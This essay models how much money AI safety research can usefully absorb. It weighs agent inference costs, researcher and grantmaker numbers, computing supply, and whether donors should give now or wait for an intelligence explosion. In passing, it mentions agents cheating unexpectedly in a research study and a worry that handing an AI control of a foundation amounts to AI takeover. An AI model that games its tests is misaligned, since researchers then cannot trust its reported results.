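A funder would have to make 2,000 grants of $5 million to spend $10 billion, but could easily spend that much on agents if the value of the results didn't matter. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that Uber encouraged its staff to use as many tokens as they could, spent a year's AI budget in four months, and then capped their spending. The field's absorptive capacity is smaller than the amount a funder could spend, and it depends on the lowest return the funder will accept on an extra dollar.

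One guess from May 2026 was that doubling the spending of AI safety non-profits, then about $1 billion a year, would halve what an extra dollar achieves. If the same is true of every later doubling, then

capacity = current spending × (what an extra dollar achieves now ÷ the least a funder will accept)

A funder who wants the last dollar to achieve at least half as much as it does today would stop at $2 billion a year, while one who accepts a tenth as much would stop at $10 billion. Their estimates of how much money the field can absorb would differ fivefold even if they agreed about every project in it.

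### How the estimates changed

In November 2025, an online list of ways to spend very large sums on AI safety put computing for safety research at very roughly $100 million a year. Its author gave no figure for AI research agents, because they couldn't yet do the research, but thought donors might one day be able to spend almost without limit on them. Researchers outside the AI companies rarely felt short of computing power, while those inside found huge amounts of it useful. The author suspected that the outside researchers hadn't thought hard enough about what they would do with more.

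The largest item on the list was pay. In the most optimistic case, donors would offer $100 million a year to each of 50 exceptional people and $10 million a year to each of 200 more junior people, or $7 billion a year in total. At Forethought's staff costs, the same money would employ about 22,000 people, if that many could be found.

The blank entry for agents was out of date within five months, when Wen and colleagues published their weak-to-strong results. The May 2026 estimate put the money available for AI safety at almost $100 billion, about 30 times what the field's organisations could use. It identified only two ways to spend the money that had no clear limit. One was paying for AI labour on safety during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress is much faster than ever before. The other was buying control of distant galaxies afterwards, which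 assumes that property rights survive and looked like a worse use of money than ordinary safety grants.

By the middle of the year, another estimate put donations to AI safety non-profits at about $1.6 billion for 2026, growing 1.6-fold a year. Its author tentatively thought donors could spend tens of billions on computing during an intelligence explosion, but only about $7 billion on non-profits before AI far surpasses people. Both totals are in today's money, which makes them look small. If spending starts at $1.5 billion a year and grows by a factor g each year, while donors' investments grow by a factor r, the sum they need to set aside now is

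$1.5 billion ÷ (ln r − ln g) = $1.5 billion ÷ (ln 2 − ln 1.6) = $6.7 billion

This assumes that donors double their money every year. If they earned 10 percent a year instead, five years of the same spending would cost about $22 billion. So the claim that non-profits can use only a small fraction of the money depends heavily on AI shares continuing to rise rapidly.

The same author guessed that $1 billion of extra grants today does about 0.15 percent as much good as preventing an AI takeover, and that $1 billion of computing bought later would do about 0.04 percent. If the guess about doublings is also right, grants to organisations remain the better use of money until they reach about $6 billion a year. If donors invest very well in the meantime, the figure for computing rises to perhaps 0.1 percent, and computing becomes the better use once grants reach $2.4 billion a year. These numbers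 are little more than intuitions, and the author calls the ones for computing very unstable. Still, they suggest that even somebody enthusiastic about buying AI labour would fund organisations first.

Higher figures mostly come from people reasoning about how much money is needed. In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, Hobbhahn wants funders to aim for $1 billion to $50 billion a year within two or three years, because he thinks very capable AI may arrive soon. *$1 billion is not enough* argues that the OpenAI Foundation alone should spend tens of billions a year. A commenter replied that nobody has good data on what such spending would achieve. For comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026).

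### How many researchers are there?

A count from September 2025 found about 600 people working full time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The technical group had been growing by 21 percent a year, and at that rate would reach about 730 in 2026.

The true number is probably higher. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* extended the whole count to about 1,400 people, and a Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that this was too low because the count had missed academics and some staff at AI companies. Each new version of the count had also raised the figures for earlier years, which one reader took as a sign that the true number was 50 to 100 percent higher than the latest version showed. The upper end of that range would double the count of technical researchers from 730 to 1,460.

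Some AI safety researchers work at AI companies and don't need donors to buy their tokens, so 1,000 may be too high. Either way, the field is tiny compared with AI development as a whole. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that 519,000 people in the United States were working on the technical development of AI systems in March 2026.

### A simple model

If money reaches research through people, then

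yearly absorption = researchers × (cost of employment + inference each can direct well)

The table uses Forethought's cost of about $320,000 per staff member. The two daily rates are how much OpenAI's median and 90th-percentile researchers were using in August. The table assumes 250 days of use a year, since agents can keep running while a researcher is on holiday.

| Technical researchers | Employment | Inference at $600 a day | Inference at $7,000 a day | Daily rate needed to use $10 billion of inference |
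|---|---|---|---|---|
| 730 | $234 million | $110 million | $1.28 billion | $54,800 |
| 1,000 | $320 million | $150 million | $1.75 billion | $40,000 |
| 1,460 | $467 million | $219 million | $2.56 billion | $27,400 |

Doubling the headcount changes the estimate much less than moving from one daily rate to the other, and the daily rate has been changing fast. The investor Tunguz read OpenAI's chart as showing that the median researcher used $14 a day in late March. Anyone who built this model then would have concluded that 1,000 researchers could use $3.5 million of inference a year, compared with $150 million by August.

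That trend can't be reliably extended for another five months, and falling token prices put downward pressure on spending. An index of token prices cited by ITPro fell from over $2 per million tokens in June to 99 cents in early September. If researchers gave their agents the same work at half the price, the field would absorb half as much money.

The model can also be applied to PierreChuzeville's scenario, in which $6.84 billion a year reaches AI safety from 2028. If the number of technical researchers grows by 21 percent a year from 1,000, there will be about 1,460 in 2028. For technical research to absorb all the money, each researcher would have to use $17,400 of inference a day, two and a half times the rate of OpenAI's heaviest tenth of users.

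### Spending limited by supervision

The amount a project spends on computing per hour of human work is a better guide than OpenAI's figures to how much researchers can direct well. In the earlier examples, it ranged from $26 for small-model runs to $310 for the AES attack and $900 for week-long searches on large models, counting both tokens and chips. If 1,000 researchers each have 1,600 hours a year for research, the field could use the following amounts.

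| Share of research time spent on agent projects | Small-model runs | Projects like the AES attack | Large-model searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $10 million | $124 million | $360 million |
| 50% | $21 million | $248 million | $720 million |
| 100% | $42 million | $496 million | $1.44 billion |

A realistic figure for today is probably in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, since researchers have other work to do and few projects use as much computing as the large searches. Even if everyone spent half their time on agents, spending $10 billion would mean $12,500 of computing for each hour of human work, about 14 times as much as those searches used.

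Halving the supervision each project needs would double every number in the table. Tools that make agents' work easier to check could therefore raise the field's capacity as much as doubling its staff would, and they would probably be available sooner.

### How much inference is worth buying

A researcher may be able to direct more inference than is worth paying for. Given the uplift in the value of a researcher's output, the most a funder should pay for a year of inference is

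(uplift − 1) × value of a researcher's year without agents

Suppose the funder values that year at the $320,000 it costs.

| Uplift in value | Most worth paying per year | Per working day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $160,000 | $640 |
| 2 | $320,000 | $1,280 |
| 3 | $640,000 | $2,560 |

OpenAI's median rate passes this test with an uplift of about 1.5, which is within the range technical workers reported to METR. A rate of $7,000 a day requires an uplift of 6.5, and $40,000 a day requires 32.

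A funder who can't find anyone else to hire may value a researcher's year at much more than its cost. If the year is worth $1 million, spending $7,000 a day on inference breaks even at an uplift of only 2.75, and spending $40,000 a day breaks even at 11. This is the best argument for spending heavily on inference when researchers are scarce. But at these uplifts the budget as a whole only breaks even, and because returns diminish, a sensible budget would be smaller.

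### Which limit comes first?

A shortage of good tests, supervisors, grantmakers or computing could each limit how much the field can spend. To compare these limits, suppose the field puts the money into large-model searches, which use a lot of computing and relatively little human time. Each search costs about $73,000, and a team repeats it four times a year as models change. Building a test takes 40 hours, and checking the results of each search takes another 40.

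| Yearly spending on tokens and chips | Problems with good tests | Full-time people | Grantmakers | Chips running all year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | 520 | 65 | 2 to 5 | 3,800 |
| $1.75 billion | 6,000 | 750 | 18 to 58 | 44,000 |
| $10 billion | 34,000 | 4,300 | 100 to 333 | 254,000 |

The field would run out of suitable tests before anything else. The August study had tests for ten faults, which would use $2.9 million a year on these terms. Even that is an overestimate, because one search covered all ten faults at once. Building 520 tests would take 13 people a year, which is affordable. It would be harder to find 520 different safety problems on which a higher score reliably means a safer model. A funder with $150 million for agents should therefore probably start by paying people to look for such problems.

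The supply of supervisors limits how much the field can absorb to somewhere below $1.75 billion, because at that level the searches would occupy three-quarters of a field of 1,000 people, leaving little time for other work. If the money went instead to new small-model runs, which need 80 hours of human work for every $2,112 of computing, spending $150 million would require about 3,500 people.

The field could recruit some of the people it needs from consulting firms. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) gave a central estimate of 1,121 strong machine learning researchers at 403 such firms with nearly 3.3 million employees, with an 80 percent interval from 252 to 3,165. Of 97 companies approached about a trial of safety work, 20 applied, eight took part, and five earned at least a conditional recommendation. With only eight companies, the success rate is very uncertain, but a funder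 could contract such firms much faster than it could train newcomers. Recruiting all 1,121 researchers would roughly double today's field of 1,000 and make $1.75 billion manageable. Even recruiting 3,165 would leave the field just short of the 4,300 people that $10 billion requires.

Fellowships are a larger source of people, with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows due to finish in 2026. Most are junior and need supervision themselves, and the field has too few research managers to provide it.

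Grantmakers matter most when money goes to many small organisations. The range in the table assumes that each grantmaker directs between $30 million and $100 million a year, as Coefficient Giving expects of a new hire. The world has perhaps 50 AI safety grantmakers. At that rate, they are enough for $1.75 billion but too few for $10 billion, unless most of the money goes out in very large grants.

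People disagree about whether grantmakers are a bottleneck. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* calculated that the field has only 28 workers for each grantmaker and thought one person should be able to handle more. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that grantmakers should instead be compared with the people who could be working on AI safety if somebody funded them. The organisation's record supports the reply. Its technical safety grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025 as the team tripled in size, and a grantmaker there thought the money had done about as much good per dollar as before. The grantmaker was judging the team's own grants, but a team that had run out of good projects would have struggled to spend three times as much.

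### Could donors buy enough computing?

Tokens would not be scarce if the field spent $10 billion a year on them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough computing to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. At the price of Claude Fable 5.2, $10 billion a year, or $27 million a day, would buy about 680 billion output tokens a day, which is 7 percent of what OpenAI alone could produce. Some of the budget would also go toward agents re-reading their records, so the actual share of output would be smaller.

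Chips for experiments are harder to get. The searches in the table would keep about 254,000 chips running all year, and AI companies already have uses for almost every chip they control. OpenAI reported that in August, after new security rules restricted work on its Astra models, the number of chips allocated to one kind of training for those models fell by 59 percent in a week. About 85 percent of the freed chips went to other models. Outside buyers would have to outbid companies that can reassign chips that quickly.

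Supply could become the main limit during an intelligence explosion, when some donors most want to buy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* divides OpenAI's 10 trillion tokens by the 500,000 that models wrote on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, which gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems. A company that could use 20 million automated researchers to improve its own models would have little reason to rent them to a charity at the list price. A donor who planned to buy at that point would want a contract for computing power well before the explosion.

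### When agents make a hire more valuable

In the model, each new researcher increases what the field can spend by their salary plus $150,000 of inference that they can direct. As long as the number of supervisors limits spending, agents make hiring people who can supervise them more valuable.

Suppose a funder values a senior researcher's year of work at $500,000, and $150,000 of inference doubles what that person produces. The year's output is then worth $1 million, or $850,000 after paying for the inference, so the funder should be willing to pay 70 percent more for a second senior researcher. Agents may instead lower the value of a junior researcher. Suppose a junior researcher's year was worth $300,000, of which $180,000 came from coding and running experiments. If agents can do that part for $30,000, it is worth no more than that to an employer, and the whole year is worth at most $150,000.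 That is less than most salaries in the field, so hiring a junior researcher would make sense mainly as an investment in a future supervisor.

Agents could eventually lower the value of senior hires too, if they became reliable at choosing projects and judging results. In the March study of consultants, no AI model passed the work trial that people took, but models have improved a lot since. OpenAI says it reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If such a system could supervise other agents, and people had good reason to trust it, the amount of money the field could absorb would no longer be proportional to the number of researchers. Tests and chips would limit it instead, and $10 billion a year would seem much less strange.

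### Would advocacy go short?

Some people in the field object that donors who choose causes by how much money the causes can absorb will end up paying for uncontroversial technical work, such as using agents to improve training methods. Much of the new money will come from people with shares in Anthropic, who are unlikely to fund campaigns to pause AI development. AI companies might have done some of the technical work anyway, and they can ignore the results unless a law requires them to act. These critics think the field is short of political pressure, which another billion dollars of research would do little to create.

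The AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in the United States in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for safety measures, spent $310,000. American law makes it harder for foundations to narrow this gap. Good Ventures, the main funder behind Coefficient Giving, is a private foundation, so it can't pay for election campaigns and faces tight restrictions on funding lobbying. Individuals can give their own money to both campaigns and lobbying.

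Advocacy could also absorb a lot of money. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that donors could usefully give perhaps hundreds of millions more a year to reduce catastrophic risks. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* disputes this, pointing out that Americans will spend $20 billion on the 2026 election and probably much more in 2028. It also argues that giving now builds the organisations and experience that later donations will need.

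Election spending shows that campaigns can absorb the money, but not that they would use it well. The November 2025 list gave about $500 million a year as a reasonable limit for spending on public awareness of AI risk. Its author couldn't easily find an American awareness campaign costing more than about $80 million a year, and thought that spending on the scale of Coca-Cola's advertising would backfire. An advocacy group funded by people with large stakes in one AI company would also face questions about whose interests it served.

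If donors have more money than the field can use, paying for agents doesn't have to take money from advocacy. The two still compete for the attention of donors and grantmakers, and agents are easier to fund because they need fewer new organisations. A donor worried about this could set the advocacy budget first. A hundred times what the CAIS Action Fund spent in 2025 would be $31 million a year, about a fifth of what 1,000 safety researchers would spend on inference at OpenAI's median rate.

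## Deciding when to spend

Donors who can't spend $10 billion well next year could invest it and buy agent work later. By then, agents may do more for each dollar and need less supervision. William MacAskill and Tom Davidson, both senior research fellows at Forethought, made the case for waiting in its July 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* The podcast was an informal conversation about early-stage research.

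They argue that anyone who expects AI to transform the economy should also expect very high investment returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original sum, because the market doesn't seem to have priced in that transformation. Donors could then spend most of the money during an intelligence explosion. If AI systems could fully replace human labour, organisations could grow by buying computing power, without being limited by hiring. Donors who adapted faster than large institutions might also find what they call "crazy philanthropic bargains", such as directing AI researchers towards biodefence, interpretability or neglected parts of philosophy.

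The two also discuss the objections that new money might crowd out a donor's own, that overspending might attract grifters, and that a richer world might offer fewer good opportunities. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

MacAskill also worries that giving away huge sums well may depend on step-by-step, real-world learning that extra thinking can't speed up. This could undermine the whole argument. Agents could write a thousand plans for a research institute in an afternoon, but its founder would still have to run it for a year to find out whether good people stay. A donor who had saved everything might enter the intelligence explosion very rich but without knowing which grants work.

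### Five percent or up to half

MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give away 5 percent of their current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund replied in August that the figure should be more like 30 to 50 percent. For a donor with $10 billion, that would mean giving $3 billion to $5 billion instead of $500 million.

Manifund's main reason for spending now is that other donors will get richer too. Most people who expect an intelligence explosion already own AI shares, and many have promised to donate but can't sell yet. Suppose a donor could provide half of all philanthropic funding by giving $1 billion this year. If they wait for a tenfold return, the $100 billion a year that other donors are preparing to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, and the donor's $10 billion would be 1 percent of the total.

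This example uses a high estimate of giving to all causes, so it exaggerates how crowded AI safety would become. It also assumes that a donor's impact depends on their share of the funding. That may be roughly true today, but cheap AI labour could give the field much more to spend money on.

Manifund also objects to MacAskill's suggestion that donors might eventually let an aligned AI run their foundations. To Manifund, giving an AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. Manifund would rather expand the use of AI while people still have some control. This objection is a good reason not to wait for an AI that can run a foundation, but a weaker reason not to wait 18 months for agents that make fewer mistakes.

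MacAskill and Manifund agree that some spending now makes later giving faster and more effective, and MacAskill thinks such spending will often look like the best option. Manifund thinks ordinary donations have much of the same effect, because they get organisations started and help funders learn what succeeds. It also thinks donors could easily spend more than the hundreds of millions a year that MacAskill would give now. Manifund isn't neutral, since one of its suggestions is $100 million for its own regranting programme.

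Manifund's range of 30 to 50 percent given away by the end of 2029 makes more sense for one donor than for all donors together. If the field has almost $100 billion to draw on, as one estimate in May put it, giving away that share would mean $10 billion to $16 billion a year, which is six to ten times what AI safety non-profits receive now.

Zvi Mowshowitz, whom a reader quoted in the replies to Manifund, rejected MacAskill's view far more bluntly. He expects money to matter much less later, because people will either have lost already or be winning with plenty of funding. The post's author answered that MacAskill has a different goal. MacAskill thinks that the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so reaching the best of them matters more than preventing extinction, and that a donor may see more clearly how to reach them once the explosion has begun. But most AI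 safety research is meant to prevent a catastrophe, so even a donor who shares MacAskill's goal has reason to fund it earlier than other causes.

### How high will returns be?

A donor who expects ordinary returns has much less reason to wait. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, built a simple model for his own giving. He assumes that his money stops mattering after a "singularity" and that he wants to give an equal amount every year until then. If the singularity is equally likely to come in five years or ten, he should spread half his budget over five years and half over ten, which means giving 15 percent of his starting wealth a year for five years, then 5 percent a year. With a wider range of dates and a median of seven years, he should give about 20 percent in the first year and less after that.

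At 15 percent a year, a donor would give away 45 percent in three years, which is within Manifund's range. But the model leaves out investment returns. Dickens usually assumes 5 percent a year after inflation, which would barely change the answer. A reader suggested 50 to 100 percent, citing the record of hedge funds that bet on AI. The reader also argued that AI and its supply chains might grow from 3 percent of the world's capital to most of it over a decade, but that roughly thirtyfold gain is only about 41 percent a year, less than the reader's suggested range.

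Dickens replied that everyone else can see those funds' past results too, so prices should already reflect them. Shares that do especially well for three to five years have also tended to lag the market afterwards. For Anthropic's shares to return a hundredfold from the listing price, the company's value would have to reach $150 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year.

Earlier models also mostly favoured spending sooner. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimated that funders were spending no more than 3 percent. Without investment growth, the recommended rates would use up 14 to 73 percent of a budget in three years, compared with MacAskill's 5 percent. However, the advice depends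 heavily on when AGI, or AI with broadly human abilities, is likely to arrive. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* recommended spending nothing on research yet if AGI was very unlikely within the decade.

### A two-period example

A funder with $1 million for small-model runs like those in Anthropic's August study could spend it now or invest it for two years. At $14,112 per run, spending it now would produce about 35 usable methods if half of all runs produce one.

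Let R be the factor by which the investment grows, and Q the factor by which the cost of a usable method falls. After two years, the funder can buy R × Q times as many methods. But an early method may be worth more than a late one, because other researchers can build on it and companies can use it sooner. If one early method is worth V late ones, waiting pays only if

R × Q > V

The table assumes that token prices for a fixed level of ability fall fivefold a year, which is the low end of the recent trend. It also assumes that chip prices and wages stay at current levels and that half of all runs still succeed.

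| After two years | Cost of a run | Q | R × Q if investments earn 5% a year | R × Q if they double every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only token prices have fallen | $13,190 | 1.07 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| Agents also need half the human work | $7,190 | 1.96 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| Agents also need a tenth of the human work | $2,390 | 5.90 | 6.5 | 24 |

Cheaper tokens alone are hardly worth waiting for. Agents that need less supervision would be worth much more.

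V is harder to estimate. Suppose half the benefit of a method found today would come from models that companies train in the next two years. A method found two years from now would miss that half, so V would be 2. V is higher if other donors give more over that time. If AI safety funding grows 1.6-fold a year, it will be 2.56 times as large in two years. If, as a guess, each doubling of spending halves what an extra dollar achieves, V rises to about 5.

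With V at 5, waiting is better than spending now if agents will need only a tenth of the human work, even with ordinary returns. If they will need half, waiting is better only with very high returns. If only token prices fall, the funder should spend now. If funding instead jumps 17-fold, as in PierreChuzeville's scenario for 2028, V is about 33 and waiting isn't better in any case in the table.

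The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how much to spend now, because V falls as early spending uses up the best opportunities. Using the top row and starting from the $1.6 billion a year that AI safety non-profits receive, waiting becomes the better choice after about $300 million of extra spending if investments double every year, or about $5 billion if they earn 5 percent. Agent projects would run out of good tests long before spending reached $5 billion. The $300 million figure is close to MacAskill's hundreds of millions a year. Much of his disagreement with Manifund could therefore come from how fast each expects investments to grow compared with other donors' giving.

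### What could go wrong while the money waits

The example assumes that agents will still be for sale. If there is only a 50% chance of that, the funder should halve every R × Q in the table. With V at 5, waiting would then be better only if investments doubled every year and agents needed a tenth of the human work.

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving, discussed this problem in 80,000 Hours' *Every AI Company's Safety Plan is 'Use AI to Make AI Safe'*, an interview recorded in October 2025. She supported shifting money from researchers to inference, but asked whether companies would sell their best AI during an intelligence explosion. She also thought AI's help would be most valuable just before progress was fastest. An outside donor would find that moment hard to recognise. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how fast the company's models were improving.

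Computing could also become much more expensive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that its price could rise to $250,000 a year, 15 times the spot price when Patel wrote. Patel argues that computing is cheap partly because AI still can't do many things that top people can, and that buyers will pay much more for chips once it can. He expects prices to fall again after robots take over much of the supply chain. Until then, a 15-fold rise would bring even the cheapest run in the table to about $18,500.

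AI companies may want more computing for their own agents too. James Tillman's essay *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought, 2026) argues that some models now keep improving when they use far more computing on a task than they did in training. If so, a company might find it worthwhile to spend 100 or even 10,000 times as much on one important problem. A donor could contract for computing in advance, or buy chips and rent them out until they are needed. But neither would help if the owner of the best model refused to let others use it.

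Donors who want to spend early may also have to wait for some of the money. Canelakes reported that Anthropic's founders may have to wait up to 365 days from 18 November 2026 to sell all their shares, though they could sell some after about 180 days. A full year's wait would leave four months before March 2028, when OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher. If that system starts helping to design new models, a safety method finished in 2029 may be too late to influence how those models are built.

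AI shares may fall as well. Anthropic's employee donations, matching gifts and public benefit fund were together worth about $156 billion on 19 November and $144 billion four days later. The company's value was about 40 times its sales over the previous year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). If investors would pay only ten times sales, and sales had not grown, the shares would lose three-quarters of their value.

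A crash in AI share prices would hit many AI safety donors at once. A donor who holds AI shares will therefore tend to have the most money when the field is already well funded and the least when it is short of money. There is some reason to keep the shares, though, because they would probably do well if AI progressed very quickly, which is when safety work would be most urgent. But a donor who has promised a team three years of funding should sell enough shares to cover it.

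Donors can also change their minds. MacAskill and Davidson discuss guarding against this by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation whose constitution limits how it can be spent. The Anthropic founders' pledges are revocable, so they don't protect against this.

### What takes calendar time

Some work that a funder will need later can't be done quickly, even with more money. People can build a test in a week, but they may need a year to learn whether a better score leads to better behaviour in models that companies use. Good tests could also make later inference more valuable. Tillman expects extra computing to help most on tasks where models can recognise small improvements, and a reliable score makes them easier to recognise.

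Training supervisors takes longer. If a newcomer needs three years before supervising anyone, someone hired in January 2027 will be ready in January 2030, just after the period MacAskill and Manifund are debating. Grantmakers can be useful sooner. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that several people hired early in their careers had directed a great deal of money within 18 months. But the team can take on only a limited number of such hires before it needs more experienced managers.

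Research pipelines take time to develop because many of their faults, such as the unexpected cheating in the April study, appear only in use. A team that finds these faults now can fix its tests, then replace the agents when a better model comes out. Fifty small-model runs would cost about $700,000. Even if none produced a useful method, the team would learn how often its checks fail and how much human work each run needs.

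Other kinds of preparation can't wait either. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building an AI safety field in China, which will probably take a long time. A reader of Manifund's post mentioned growing plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions, where extra computing can't make the plants grow faster.

These preparations would cost $108 million, or about 1 percent of a $10 billion budget, so even a donor who accepts MacAskill's 5 percent could pay for all of them. Employing 50 newcomers for three years would cost $48 million at Forethought's staff costs. Ten pipelines would cost $50 million at $5 million each, and $10 million would pay about 30 people to find problems and build tests for a year. Finding the people would be harder than finding the money. If each senior researcher can train two newcomers, the 50 would need 25 senior researchers,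 who would then have less time to supervise agents.
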